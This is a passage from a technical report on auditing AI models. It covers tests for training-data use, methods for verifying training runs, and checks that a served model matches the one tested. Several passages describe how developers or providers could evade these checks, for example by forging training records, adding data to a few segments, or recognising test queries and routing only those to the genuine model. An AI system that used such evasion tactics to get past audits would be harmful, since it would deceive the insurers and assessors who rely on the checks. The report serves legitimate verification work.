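| Extraction | Word probabilities, or outputs alone for some texts | A long, distinctive passage | The training data included the passage, from some source |

### Planting a random string

A news site could add a random nine-digit number to its articles. An assessor could later calculate a model's loss on that number and on other random nine-digit numbers. If the model predicts the site's number better than almost all the others, its developer probably trained it on the articles.

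The false positive rate follows from the random draw. Let *N* be the number of possible strings, and suppose the test flags the developer when the real string ranks among the best *k*. If the developer did not train on the string, the model is independent of the draw, and each of the *N* strings was equally likely to be the real one. At most *k* of them can rank in the top *k*, so

false positive rate ≤ *k*/*N*

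The test doesn't require retraining the model or knowing what else is in its data. Instead of checking all billion nine-digit numbers, the assessor can compare the real number with 999 others drawn at random. If the real number ranks first, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 1,000.

Zhang and colleagues require that the draw be truly random and that the string be so meaningless that nobody repeats it elsewhere. The owner should also publish a commitment to the string and the test plan. Otherwise, the owner could plant a thousand strings and report only the one that ranked best.

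The guarantee covers only false accusations, so the test can still miss real use. A model may learn little from a string it trained on once, so the owner should repeat it across many pages. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a string hidden in a web page's code, but a developer's cleaning software might delete hidden text, so a visible reference number seems safer. The owner also has to plant the string before the developer collects the data, so the method doesn't work for records already collected. A hospital could still add an invented patient with a different random record number to each copy of its archive that it shares with contractors. If one of those numbers later turned up in a model, the hospital would know which copy had leaked.

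Zhang and colleagues also endorse watermarking. A text's owner rewrites it before publication to favor words from a secret random list, and an assessor later tests whether the model's outputs favor the same words. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that this can work when only 5% of the training text carries the watermark. But the owner must be willing to change the wording, which rules out contracts and real medical records.

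### Changing the order of the questions

Contamination means that the training data contain test questions or answers, which can make the model's score on that test misleading. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, detect it from the order of the questions. If the published order is arbitrary, a model that has memorized the test file will give that order a higher probability than others, while a model that has not trained on the test should not favor it.

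In the simplest version, the assessor joins the questions into one long text and calculates its probability in the published order and in *m* random orders. If *b* of the shuffled versions are more probable than the published one, then

*p* = (*b* + 1)/(*m* + 1)

This *p*-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the model had never trained on the test. With 99 shuffles, it cannot fall below 0.01, so Oren and colleagues also divide the test into 50 blocks, compare the published order of each block with the average of its shuffled orders, and check whether the differences are consistently positive. This version can give much smaller *p*-values with less computing.

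To find out what the method can detect, they trained a model with 1.4 billion weights and put test sets into its training data. With ten copies of a test, the *p*-values were below 1 in 10 billion. With one copy, they ranged from 0.16 to 0.48, so the method found nothing. It began to detect some tests at two copies and became fairly reliable at about four.

They then examined four public models on eight well-known benchmarks and found little contamination. The lowest *p*-value, 0.001, was for the Mistral model on a set of science questions. With about 30 results, there was roughly a 3% chance of getting at least one that low by luck, so this result justifies further investigation but doesn't prove contamination.

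The guarantee holds only if the published order is arbitrary. If the questions carry serial numbers or get harder as they go, any competent model will assign the published order a higher probability. Oren and colleagues suspected that at least 14 parts of one popular benchmark had this problem. They recommend that writers of new tests shuffle the questions before publishing them and announce that they did so. The method also detects only tests copied in their published order, so a model trained on shuffled or paraphrased questions would pass.

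### Testing a whole collection

Evidence too weak to show that a model was trained on one particular text can be strong when combined across many texts. If each text's score contains a small shift due to training and a lot of independent noise, averaging the scores of 100 texts leaves the shift unchanged and cuts the noise to a tenth. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues argue in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (2024) that membership inference works on language models only when it combines many texts in this way.

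Maini and colleagues call their version dataset inference. Suppose a writer suspects that a developer used her published articles.

1. She gives an arbiter the articles and a set of private texts of the same kind, such as unpublished drafts.
2. The arbiter calculates 52 membership scores for half the texts in each set and fits a formula that gives the most weight to the scores that best separate the two sets.
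3. The arbiter applies the formula to the other half and checks whether the articles differ from the drafts by more than luck would explain.

On Pythia models, with up to 1,000 texts, this test correctly detected training on all 20 parts of the Pile, and it raised no false alarms when the model had trained on neither of the sets being compared. The cutoff was a *p*-value of 0.1. At that level, a valid test would still wrongly flag one in ten developers who had not trained on the data, so a court would presumably want a stricter cutoff.

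With a good reference model, the collection can be much smaller. Banaei and colleagues estimate that if the assessor has the exact twin, 13 matched pairs of documents give an 80% chance of detecting training on a collection, with a 5% false positive rate. The assessor needs 14 pairs with a model retrained on the same data in a different order, and 87 pairs with only an earlier checkpoint.

The private texts are the test's weak point because, as Zhang and colleagues object, a finished article differs from its drafts in ways a model can pick up without training on either. Publishing a text also changes what other people write online. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked the name Harry Potter at random from a list that also included Leo Osborne. A model trained on Wikipedia and fan sites, but not on the books, would still predict "Harry Potter" far better than "Leo Osborne",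 so the test would wrongly indicate that it had trained on the books.

This objection is strong for famous works and much weaker for documents nobody discusses. A hospital could choose at random which records to keep offline and compare them with the ones it shared. The result would be convincing because the two sets would differ only by chance. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) describes a variant that needs only the model's outputs but is unreliable if the developer used fewer than half the texts in the collection.

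### Getting the text back out

The easiest evidence to explain to a judge is a model reproducing a long passage word for word. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured this for 200 books and 14 models. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They repeated this every ten characters to the end of the book.

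The probability of a continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it is usually tiny. Even a model that gave each correct token a 90% chance would produce all 50 tokens only 0.5% of the time. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token.

The researchers checked this threshold on books that the models could not have trained on. In one novel published in 2025, no passage reached a probability of even 1 in 10¹⁵, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations. They also tested Phi 4, a model whose developer did not train it on whole copyrighted books. From one of these books, it could reproduce only widely copied passages, including lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. Extraction therefore shows that the passage was in the training data, but not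 which file it came from.

The results varied widely between books. Passages covering 91% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* each had at least a 1% chance of coming out of Llama 3.1 70B word for word, compared with 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by one of the authors suing Meta. Both books are in Books3, a collection that Meta used to train the model. Across Books3, about 0.6% of sampled passages were extractable, so a developer who quotes this average and an author who quotes the *Harry Potter* figure can both be accurate.

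The method calculates probabilities for text that the assessor supplies, which is easiest with open weights. But *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports recovering two whole copyrighted books, nearly word for word, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a commercial model. The study covered only fourteen books, so it doesn't show how common such extraction is.

Extraction itself matters to the insurer. If the model can reproduce 50 tokens of a real patient's letter, the claim that its training data contain no medical records is almost certainly false, and the model might show the letter to a customer.

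### When a test finds nothing

A negative result does not prove that a developer did not use the data, though the developer may present it as proof. An extraction test finds almost nothing from *Sandman Slim*, a book that Meta did use. Membership inference has the same problem. If half the candidate letters are members, and a test flags 5% of members and 1% of non-members, an unflagged letter still has a 49% chance of being a member.

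Evidence can also fade during training. In the OLMo 2 experiment, documents inserted early had lost at least 79% of their peak effect by the end of that training stage. Later training to make the model follow instructions removed little more, leaving 89% of the average effect. On a commercial service, a filter like ChatGPT's can hide a memorized passage from an extraction test. A failed extraction does not cancel a positive membership test. Hayes and colleagues could not practically extract any of the 713 members that LiRA had correctly identified. Extracting even the easiest one with a 90% chance of success would have taken about 230,000 attempts.

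A negative result is useful when the assessor knows what the test would have detected. Because Oren and colleagues had planted test sets in their own model, they could conclude that the public models had probably not trained on most of the benchmarks more than two to ten times. The insurer's assessor could ask the developer to train a copy of the model a little further on invented hospital letters, some once and some several times. If a pooled test then detected nine out of ten planted sets of 100 letters, a negative result for a particular hospital's archive would be fairly good evidence that the developer had not used it, provided the real letters would have entered training at a similar stage. But the assessor has to know which archive to test and get matching letters from the same hospital, so this method can't verify the broader claim that the data contain no medical records.

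## Linking a declared dataset and training run to a finished model

An assessor who finds no medical records in a declared dataset still has to establish that the model was trained only on that dataset.

The finished weights contain no list of sources, and membership tests can't rule out training on archives that nobody thought to test. So researchers have looked for ways to check the training run itself, mostly from records the developer makes during training.

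### Repeating parts of the run

Training consists of many small steps. In each one, the training program takes a batch of documents, calculates how each weight should change to predict them better (the gradient), and adjusts the weights. An assessor who has the batch, the training settings and the weights from before the step can repeat it and compare the results.

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, turned this idea into a procedure. They designed it to settle disputes over who had trained a model and to check the work of hired computers, but an assessor can also use it.

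1. The developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals. It also logs the training settings, the order in which it used the data, and a hash of each batch.
2. It publishes a signed and encrypted copy of this record, which fixes the contents.
3. The assessor uses a statistical test to check that the starting weights were random. If the developer started from an existing model, that model needs a record of its own.
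4. For each pass through the data, the assessor picks the segments (the stretches between two checkpoints) in which the weights changed most. Someone who faked the record to save work would probably have left large jumps.
5. The assessor re-runs those segments and measures how far its weights are from the recorded ones. The record passes if every distance is within an agreed tolerance.

The tolerance is necessary because computers round their results, so the order of an addition can change the answer. For example, if a computer that keeps three digits adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) explains that different graphics chips split long sums differently, so two honest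 runs on different chips diverge even with the same data, order and starting weights.

Jia and colleagues measured this drift on a small image classifier. When they repeated a single training step, the result differed from the original by about 0.1% of the typical distance between two independently trained models. When they repeated the whole run, the difference was about 96% of that distance. The assessor therefore has to compare short segments of training and can't retrain the whole model and look for a match.

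If the tolerance is too tight, honest developers fail the check, but a loose tolerance makes cheating easier. Researchers have since shown that forged records can pass this kind of check. Later designs give the developer fewer choices or shrink the tolerance.

### Proof-of-training-data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a three-part method for verifying which data produced a model's weights.

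Before training, the developer commits to a dataset by hashing every document, combining the hashes with a random number and hashing the result. The final hash determines the model's starting weights and the order of the documents, so changing any document would also change the order. A developer who later presents a cleaned-up dataset would therefore need checkpoints that match a document order it never used in training.

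**Memorization check.** After training, the developer gives the assessor its data, code, settings and checkpoints. A model predicts text it has just trained on a little better than similar text it has never seen, and this advantage fades as training continues. For a document *d* and a checkpoint *W*, the researchers define memorization as

*M*(*d*, *W*) = average loss on held-out documents − loss on *d*

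In experiments, a segment's documents generally scored highest at the checkpoint saved right after that segment. The assessor can therefore test whether the developer used the documents in the declared order by taking 100 documents from a segment and counting how many scores rose by more than the median for the whole dataset. If the declared order were false, about 50 should, and the probability of 70 or more doing so by chance would be about 1 in 25,000.

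**Re-training.** The assessor re-runs segments that look suspicious, for instance because the weights moved unusually far, plus some chosen at random.

Choi and colleagues tested the method mainly on GPT-2, with 124 million weights. The memorization check could detect when a training segment skipped as little as 5% of its declared data, but it did not work well on the smallest model they tried, which had 70 million weights.

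The memorization check can't detect undeclared additions, because the assessor doesn't have the extra documents to test. Re-training did detect them. When the researchers added 50% more text of the same kind to one GPT-2 segment, or 5% more data in the form of computer code, the re-trained weights differed noticeably from the recorded ones. On the 70-million-weight model, re-training also detected an addition of about 3%.

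The insurer's problem could be much smaller than that. If 1,000 checkpoints divide a billion documents into segments of a million, 5,000 hospital files hidden in one segment would add only 0.5% to it. Choi and colleagues give no exact minimum for the amount of added data their method can detect, but they acknowledge that it would miss a modest amount added to a few segments and can't yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors.

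It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own answers, because the developer can't commit in advance to data that don't exist yet. This is a serious gap because developers now use reinforcement learning heavily after the main training run.

### What it costs to re-run 1%

Suppose the insurer's model has 100 billion weights and the developer trained it on 10 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per weight per token:

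6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations

If one graphics chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run takes about 4.2 million chip-hours. At $3 per chip-hour, that costs about $12.5 million.

| Item | Share of the run | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Re-running 10 of the 1,000 segments | 1% | $125,000 |
| Memorization checks on 1% of the documents | 1.3% | $167,000 |
| Total | 2.3% | $292,000 |

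The 1.3% figure comes from Choi and colleagues. Their checks need four loss calculations for each sampled document, and each calculation takes about a third as much computing as a training step. The total cost is close to the price of the most limited kind of assessment, but it excludes staff and storage. To resume training from a checkpoint, the assessor also needs the optimizer's internal state, so each checkpoint might take up 1.2 terabytes, and all of them together 1.2 petabytes. For a run that cost $1 billion, the same checks would cost about $23 million.

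The chance that a 1% sample (ten of 1,000 segments) catches cheating depends on how many segments the developer altered. If the developer added a detectable amount of data to every segment, any of the ten would reveal it. If it altered 100 segments, the chance that at least one is in the sample is about 65%. If it altered only one, the chance is 1%, unless an unusual weight change exposes that segment.

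The assessor also needs suitable hardware. Choi and colleagues suggest that if it has none, the developer could re-run a chosen segment on its own machines, saving checkpoints closer together so that the assessor has less to repeat.

### Shrinking the tolerance

Comparing gradients instead of weights can make re-running more sensitive, because a small deviation can disappear by the time the program has updated the weights. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, set the tolerance by measuring how much gradients differ between honest runs on ten kinds of graphics chip. With the training settings held fixed, they wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest segments. Their method caught every attack they tried, while proof-of-learning and a test based on proof-of-training-data each missed some. OVIG increased the computing needed by 14.3%.

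The method is designed for customers that specify the data and hire a contractor to fine-tune a model, where the contractor might cut corners. It could also work on a developer that has committed to its own data, but the assessors would have to see the data they replay. It is not meant to catch changes too small to show up in the gradients.

Srivastava and colleagues removed the rounding differences by having the developer calculate at higher precision than the model needs and log which way it rounded in borderline cases, so that an assessor could round the same way. The method gave identical results on three types of NVIDIA chip for models with up to 117 million weights.

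In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) scaled exact replay up to a language model with 1.6 billion weights. Their software fixes the order of every addition, which makes it somewhat slower but lets anyone repeat any training step on an ordinary computer and get exactly the same bits. They have published the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. No single person could realistically repeat the whole run on such a computer, so they want many volunteers to check a few steps each.

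Exact replay reveals even a single undeclared document in a checked step, because one is enough to change the result. The remaining risk is that nobody checks the step that used the document. Donaghy and colleagues note that a few documents can be enough to plant a backdoor, so people would have to check every step to show that no undeclared documents were used.

Larger developers may be able to do something similar. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes the training system of DeepSeek-V4, a large Chinese model, as deterministic from end to end. But a deterministic system may reproduce its results only on the same kind of machine, so an assessor might have to use the developer's hardware.

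### ZkAudit and its successors

All these methods require someone other than the developer to see at least some of the data. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit et al., 2024) describes ZkAudit, a system that avoids this with zero-knowledge proofs. The developer commits to its dataset and final weights, and proves that training on that dataset, from a random start or a public model, produced those weights. An assessor can then ask for any calculation on the same data, such as a count of suspected medical records, and get the answer with a proof that it is correct.

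The proof covers every update to the weights, so it would rule out even a single extra document in the training data. However, if training started from a public model, the proof doesn't cover the data used to train that model. It also can't show that the committed data are harmless.

The researchers tested ZkAudit on small image classifiers and a simple movie recommender. At the highest precision they tested, proving one training step on a single image took 328 seconds, and checking the proof took about a hundredth of a second. They estimated that proving a whole fine-tuning run could cost as little as $282 with almost no loss of accuracy. A copyright check on 1,020 flower photographs cost $108, or about 10 cents each. At that rate, checking a billion documents would cost around $100 million, not including the cost of proving the training run.

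In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) write that proving a language model's full training would take a prohibitive amount of computation. They cite a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of an older image model. Even at that speed, proving 100,000 steps one after another would take almost three years.

Their own system proves how well a committed checkpoint performs on test material the assessor picks afterwards. For a model with 13 billion weights, the main operations took 131 seconds to prove. The proof doesn't connect the checkpoint to any training data, despite the words "proof of training" in the paper's title, so it can't help the insurer with its claim about medical records.

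Some other proposals cover only fine-tuning. *ZKPROV* (2025) links a fine-tuned language model to an authorized dataset without proving the training computation, so it needs less computing but probably gives weaker evidence that the developer used no other data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) is meant to prove which batches and updates a fine-tuning run used. Neither method would reveal hospital files in the data used to train the model before fine-tuning.

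### Training inside a secure enclave

Attested training could answer the insurer's question with much less computing. The enclave would run the training program and sign a statement linking the hashes of the data files to the hash of the finished weights. If the program could read nothing else, the statement would show that the declared data alone produced the weights.

Training a large model entirely inside the enclave of an ordinary processor is often impractical, according to *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026). The paper's design keeps the model's official state in the enclave, sends the heavy calculations to unprotected GPUs, and repeats a random sample of them inside the enclave. Newer hardware may make this workaround unnecessary. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes systems that extend protection and attestation to several GPUs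 and encrypt the links between them.

The hardware attacks of 2026 are a greater concern here than in a short test, because the developer may control the machines for months. Srivastava and colleagues warn that extracting the signing key from even one chip destroys the guarantee, and a large run uses thousands of chips. An assessor should therefore also re-run some randomly chosen segments of the run, so that a forged attestation alone is not enough to pass.

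Attestation also has to cover every stage of training. If the developer attests the main training run and then fine-tunes the model on an ordinary server, the assessor can't tell what data went into the fine-tuning.

### Accounting for computing power

An assessor can also compare the computing power a developer had with what its declared work needed. If the records account for 4.2 million chip-hours but the machines' logs show 5 million for the same run, the developer has to explain the other 800,000. Brundage and colleagues say that assessors should see confidential information, including how computing power is allocated.

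Accounting for a developer's chip-hours works best for finding large discrepancies. A company with 20,000 chips has about 175 million chip-hours a year. If the assessor can't explain 5% of them, those 8.8 million hours would be enough for two undeclared runs the size of the insurer's model. Getting the unexplained share below 5% is hard because chips sit idle, runs crash, and researchers try many experiments that they never write up. The same chips may serve customers during the day and train models at night. The developer can also rent more chips from a cloud company, so the assessor needs outside records such as invoices and electricity bills.

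Accounting for the computing power used in training can't detect small additions to the data, so it can't show that a particular dataset was left out. If each of the 5,000 hospital files has 1,000 tokens, training the insurer's model on them takes only about two chip-hours.

### Models with no record from the time

The developer of a model already on sale may have kept checkpoints and logs but never committed to them. An assessor can still re-run segments of the training run and use the memorization check to gather evidence that the model was trained on the declared documents in roughly the declared order. Old backups help if an outside company can confirm their dates.

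However, a matching record is weaker evidence when the developer could have prepared it afterwards. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that reproducing a logged computation shows only that it is plausible, because more than one checkpoint may fall within the tolerance. If the intermediate checkpoints are gone, even an honest developer can't prove its case by retraining the model, because rounding differences would produce different weights.

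No present method can prove that such a model learned from the declared data and nothing else. A later model that starts from its weights has the same problem, however carefully the developer records the new training. To get this proof, the insurer would have to wait for a model that the developer trains from random weights, committing to the data before the first step and recording every stage after it.

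## Confirming that the model tested is the model in use

A complete training record links the data to a set of weights, but the service that the insurer's customers use may run on different weights. Suppose release 4.2 never gives a harmful answer to a request about poison, but the provider (the company that runs the service, which may be the developer or a reseller) sends 5% of requests to a smaller, cheaper model that gives a harmful answer to 1 in 20 of them. The service then gives a harmful answer to 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 of requests, or 2.5 in 1,000, when the promise was fewer than 1 in 1,000. The assessor's report on release 4.2 would be accurate, but it would be of little use to the insurer because it wouldn't cover the smaller model.

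### Substitution and routine updates

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai et al., 2025) defines model substitution as a provider covertly using a different model from the one it advertises and bills for. The usual motive is to save money. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways to do that while billing under the same model name: storing the weights with fewer bits each (quantization), skipping layers, dropping the early part of a long conversation, cutting the time the model spends reasoning, using cheaper hidden instructions, and returning a stored answer to a similar earlier question.

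Some of these changes leave the weights untouched. If someone deletes a hidden instruction never to discuss lethal doses, the weights still match their published hash, but the refusal rate measured in March may no longer hold.

Providers also change their services for good reasons, and an outside test can detect a change but not the reason for it. The assessor has to compare the date of the change with the provider's announcements, its deployment log and the version name on the insurer's bills. If the provider announced release 4.3 and billed for it, the change was a routine update, and the insurer needs a new test because the old conclusion no longer applies. If the bills still list 4.2, the change was a substitution or a mistake, such as a faulty routing rule.

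Intent is hard to prove, and the insurer's customers face the same risk whatever the provider intended. The contract should therefore list the changes that require notice, so that making any of them without notice is a breach regardless of motive. The list should name quantization, because a provider may sincerely regard a compressed model as the same model.

### Comparing two sets of responses

An assessor with only black-box access can compare the service's responses with those of a trusted copy of the model. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin treat this as a two-sample test. The assessor sends the same prompts to both with the same settings and tests whether the two sets of responses could have come from the same distribution.

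Their test scores the similarity *k* of two responses by comparing them position by position and counting matching characters. If *x* and *x*′ are responses from the trusted copy, and *y* and *y*′ are responses from the service, the distance between the two sets is

MMD² = average *k*(*x*, *x*′) + average *k*(*y*, *y*′) − 2 × average *k*(*x*, *y*)

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is close to zero when both sets of responses come from the same distribution, because responses are then as similar across the sets as within them.

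Suppose a prompt allows only the answers "yes" and "no", and *k* is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The trusted copy returns "yes" 80% of the time and the service 60%. Two responses from the trusted copy match with probability 0.68, two from the service with probability 0.52, and one from each with probability 0.56. The distance is 0.68 + 0.52 − 1.12 = 0.08. To check whether chance alone could produce a distance this large, the assessor can pool all the responses, split them at random many times and recalculate the distance for each split.

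With an average of ten responses per prompt, this test had a median power (chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% across the alterations the researchers tried. In the summer of 2024, they applied it to 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which companies serve a model) for four of Meta's Llama models. At 11 of them, the responses differed from those of the weights Meta had published. With a false positive rate of 5% per test, we would expect only one or two such results by chance. The differences don't mean that the providers cheated, because a provider could have compressed the weights and said so, or added a watermark.

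The test is much weaker when the provider replaces only some of the responses. If a share ρ comes from a substitute, the service's distribution moves only a fraction ρ of the way toward the substitute's, and MMD² shrinks to ρ² of its value under full replacement. The number of responses needed grows roughly as 1/ρ². A 5% share requires about 400 times as many, so ten responses per prompt become 4,000. *API-TAIL* (2026), which proposes another test, calls small shares the hard and economically relevant case, since the provider saves money while most responses stay the same.

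The assessor also needs a trusted copy of the model, which it can download for Llama but not for a closed model. For a closed model, it could compare the responses it collected in the March test with new ones in June. That would reveal a change since March, but not a substitution that was already in place when the test began. A developer could solve this by letting the assessor collect reference responses directly from the committed checkpoint.

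### Distinguishing a cheaper model from a changed setting

Newer tests extract more information from each response by using the trusted copy's word probabilities. *DiFR* (2025) describes one by Zhu and colleagues that takes a single response per prompt from the service and about 100 from the trusted copy, then ranks them by how the copy scores their tokens. If the service runs the same model, its response is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so if its responses keep landing near one end, it probably runs something else. Because the test sends each prompt to the service only once, the provider is less likely to notice it.

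The provider's settings complicate all these comparisons. For example, temperature controls how often a model picks a less likely word, and an honest provider may use a different temperature from the assessor's without documenting it. *API-TAIL* warns that such choices look like model substitution when the assessor compares against only one reference setup.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) measures how serious the confusion is. The table shows how often its test flagged different changes with a sample size of 80.

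| What the provider changed | How often the test flagged it |
|---|---|
| Temperature, slightly | 8% |
| Temperature, to a much higher setting | 30% |
| Temperature, to zero | 60% |
| Amount of reasoning, between the lowest and highest settings | 61% |
| The model itself | 78% |

The test is about ten times as likely to flag a change of model as a slight change in temperature, so it distinguishes those two cases well. But it is only 1.3 times as likely to flag a change of model as a large change in the amount of reasoning. An assessor who gets a flag should therefore ask whether the settings have changed before accusing anyone of changing the model.

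The two papers also classify that change differently. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* treats a different reasoning setting as an honest adjustment, while Song counts a reduced reasoning budget as a way of cheating customers. For the insurer, whether the change matters depends on the claim being checked. If the assessor measured the refusal rate at the highest reasoning setting, a service running at the lowest setting is not the one that passed.

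A dishonest provider can also evade the tests. Cai and colleagues consider providers that randomly send some queries to a substitute model, or that recognize test questions and send only those to the right model. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) reports that tests based on output behavior or style are often unreliable against realistic substitution. The paper tries to detect substitution from the reasoning summaries that some services show, because customers of hosted models often see little else.

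### Tracking word probabilities over time

If the service returns word probabilities, an assessor can monitor it cheaply by sending the same prompt every day and recording the probability of the first word of the answer.

Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 80%, and hardware noise moves each reading of that probability by about one percentage point. The average of 100 readings then has a standard error of 0.1 points. If the provider compresses the model and the probability drops to 79%, the difference between the average of 100 readings before and 100 after is about seven standard errors, far more than noise would produce. An assessor who could only count how often the service answered "yes" would need about 163,000 responses before the change and as many after it to see the drop equally clearly.

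Such monitoring shows that something changed on a certain day, but the assessor still has to ask for the cause, because a new type of chip could also shift the probabilities. A provider that recognizes the daily prompt could keep a copy of the old model to answer it, so the assessor should rotate its prompts and send them from ordinary accounts. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* found that word probabilities are stronger evidence than text alone, but many services don't return them.

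### Recomputing a response

With the provider's help, an assessor can check a particular response instead of a whole distribution. Models usually choose each token with a random draw, using random numbers generated from a starting number called a seed. An assessor who has the weights, the full prompt and the seed can repeat every draw and compare the resulting tokens with those in the response.

Exact matching fails even for honest providers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that services give varying answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely token. Rounding causes much of this variation, as it does when an assessor repeats a training run. One changed token also changes everything after it, which the assessor can avoid by feeding the service's response into the trusted copy and checking one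 token at a time.

*DiFR* describes a way to tell noise from cheating. In one common way of sampling, the computer adds a random number to each candidate token's score and picks the token with the highest total. Suppose the trusted copy, using the service's seed, gives "covered" a total of 4.41 and "included" 4.40, but the service wrote "included". A rounding difference of 0.02 would explain that. If the service instead wrote "excluded", which has a total of 1.90, rounding could not explain the gap. Over many tokens, a substitute model produces larger gaps than the few tiny ones an honest service produces.

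The method needed at most 300 tokens, about the length of one or two help-line replies, to distinguish a model compressed to four bits per weight from the original almost perfectly (AUROC above 0.999). It needs so little text because many different responses are plausible for a given model, but very few fit a given seed. The two sides should agree in advance on a rule for choosing seeds, so that the provider can't search for one that makes a cheaper model's response look right.

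Song objects that the customer of a closed model never has the weights, the hidden instructions or the seed. The insurer doesn't have them, but an embedded assessor could do the recomputation on the developer's premises, on machines that the team running the service doesn't control. This seems the most practical check available now for a closed model.

### Attested serving

A provider can also run the whole service in a secure enclave and give customers an attestation of what it loaded. The attestation can cover the filters and hidden instructions too, if they are part of the attested software. Anthropic has suggested extending its own confidential systems this way, so that the model loader would require a signature from a safety classifier before the model could run.

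An attestation alone doesn't show that the enclave produced a given response, since the provider could display an enclave running the stated model and answer customers from another machine. The enclave should therefore sign every response with a key that never leaves it. The hardware attacks of 2026 still apply. Song adds that the method depends on particular chips and does not extend to Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium AI chips.

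### How FlashProve works

A zero-knowledge proof of each response would not depend on a chip maker, but speed has been the obstacle. The overview of *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that such proofs have historically been many orders of magnitude slower than running the model, and that the gap has been narrowing over the past two years.

In November 2026, Anthropic and academic collaborators released FlashProve, a research prototype for proofs of this kind. According to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), it should catch, for example, a routing service that secretly swaps in another model to save money or an attacker who tampers with the stream of tokens.

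1. The provider encodes the model's weights and publishes a commitment to them. This takes about 39 minutes, and one commitment covers about 16 million requests.
2. The provider answers the customer as usual and keeps a full record of the request.
3. Later, separate hardware runs the request again through a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, and records each multiplication, rounding and other operation.
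4. The prover program generates a proof that these operations followed the agreed rules, used the committed weights and led to the given output.
5. The customer checks the proof on an ordinary processor, using the commitment, the input and the output.

The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta with 400 billion parameters. Maverick is a mixture of experts, so only part of the network, about 17 billion parameters, runs for each token. FlashProve has to prove only that part and the choice of which part to run.

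*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a FlashProve proof for a 1,024-token request takes up 18.78 MB. Checking it takes about 17 seconds with 24 processor threads and 21 seconds with one. *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (孙, 2026), a Chinese press account of the technical report, compares this with VerInf, an earlier open-source system. VerInf took about 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of the same model, and its 93.6 GB proof took 17.7 hours to check. The account notes that the two tests used different hardware and settings.

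Proving is still slow. On one H100, a graphics chip made for data centers, a single proof takes about 58 seconds and a batch of 24 takes about 223 seconds. Per chip, proving takes about 72 times as long as an ordinary serving program takes to read the same requests, and about 94 times as long at the heaviest load tested. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that increasing the batch size to 64 raises the speed only from about 111 to 123 tokens a second and is unreliable on chips with 80 GB of memory.

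### What one FlashProve proof covers

By default, one proof checks one token. According to 孙's account of the technical report, the main test confirms that the first token after the prompt was the committed model's top choice at that position. Solberg (2026), who built a competing system, gives the same description in *Sable*.

The quoted speed of 110 tokens a second can mislead because it counts every token in each request's 1,024-token window, including the prompt. In the default test, the prover checked 24 output tokens in 223 seconds, or about one every nine seconds. FlashProve can also check every token of a stored reply. This didn't take measurably longer, so it checked about 39 tokens a second. But according to Solberg, that option uses a looser standard than "the model's top choice".

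FlashProve's default proof can't confirm that a service sampled its tokens fairly, and a service running at an ordinary temperature often picks a token other than the top one. A reply that someone has cut short also passes as a complete one, because every token in it is genuine. For example, if the help line writes, "Your policy covers this operation unless you had the condition before you joined", the proof would still pass if the customer received only the first five words.

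The request can't exceed 1,024 tokens, which rules out most long conversations and documents. The customer also needs the complete input to check a proof, so hidden instructions are a problem unless the provider discloses them to the customer or to an assessor. The proof covers only the model, so it can't show that the provider's filter was switched on.

The more basic difficulty is that FlashProve proves the output of a whole-number version of the model, while services normally run on floating-point numbers, which round differently. Solberg reports that FlashProve's version and the 16-bit original had different top choices at 6.8% of positions in one set of encyclopedia text and 9.4% in another. An honest provider that serves the original can't prove its answers at those positions. To do so, it would have to serve customers the whole-number version instead.

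The developers used Lean, a proof-checking language, to prove that the protocol is sound and hides the weights. Pogorelec reports that they don't guarantee that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match. The prover program has no formal check. An error in the prover matters less for detecting a substituted model, since the customer relies on the verifier, but it could still leak information about the weights.

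### Two other designs

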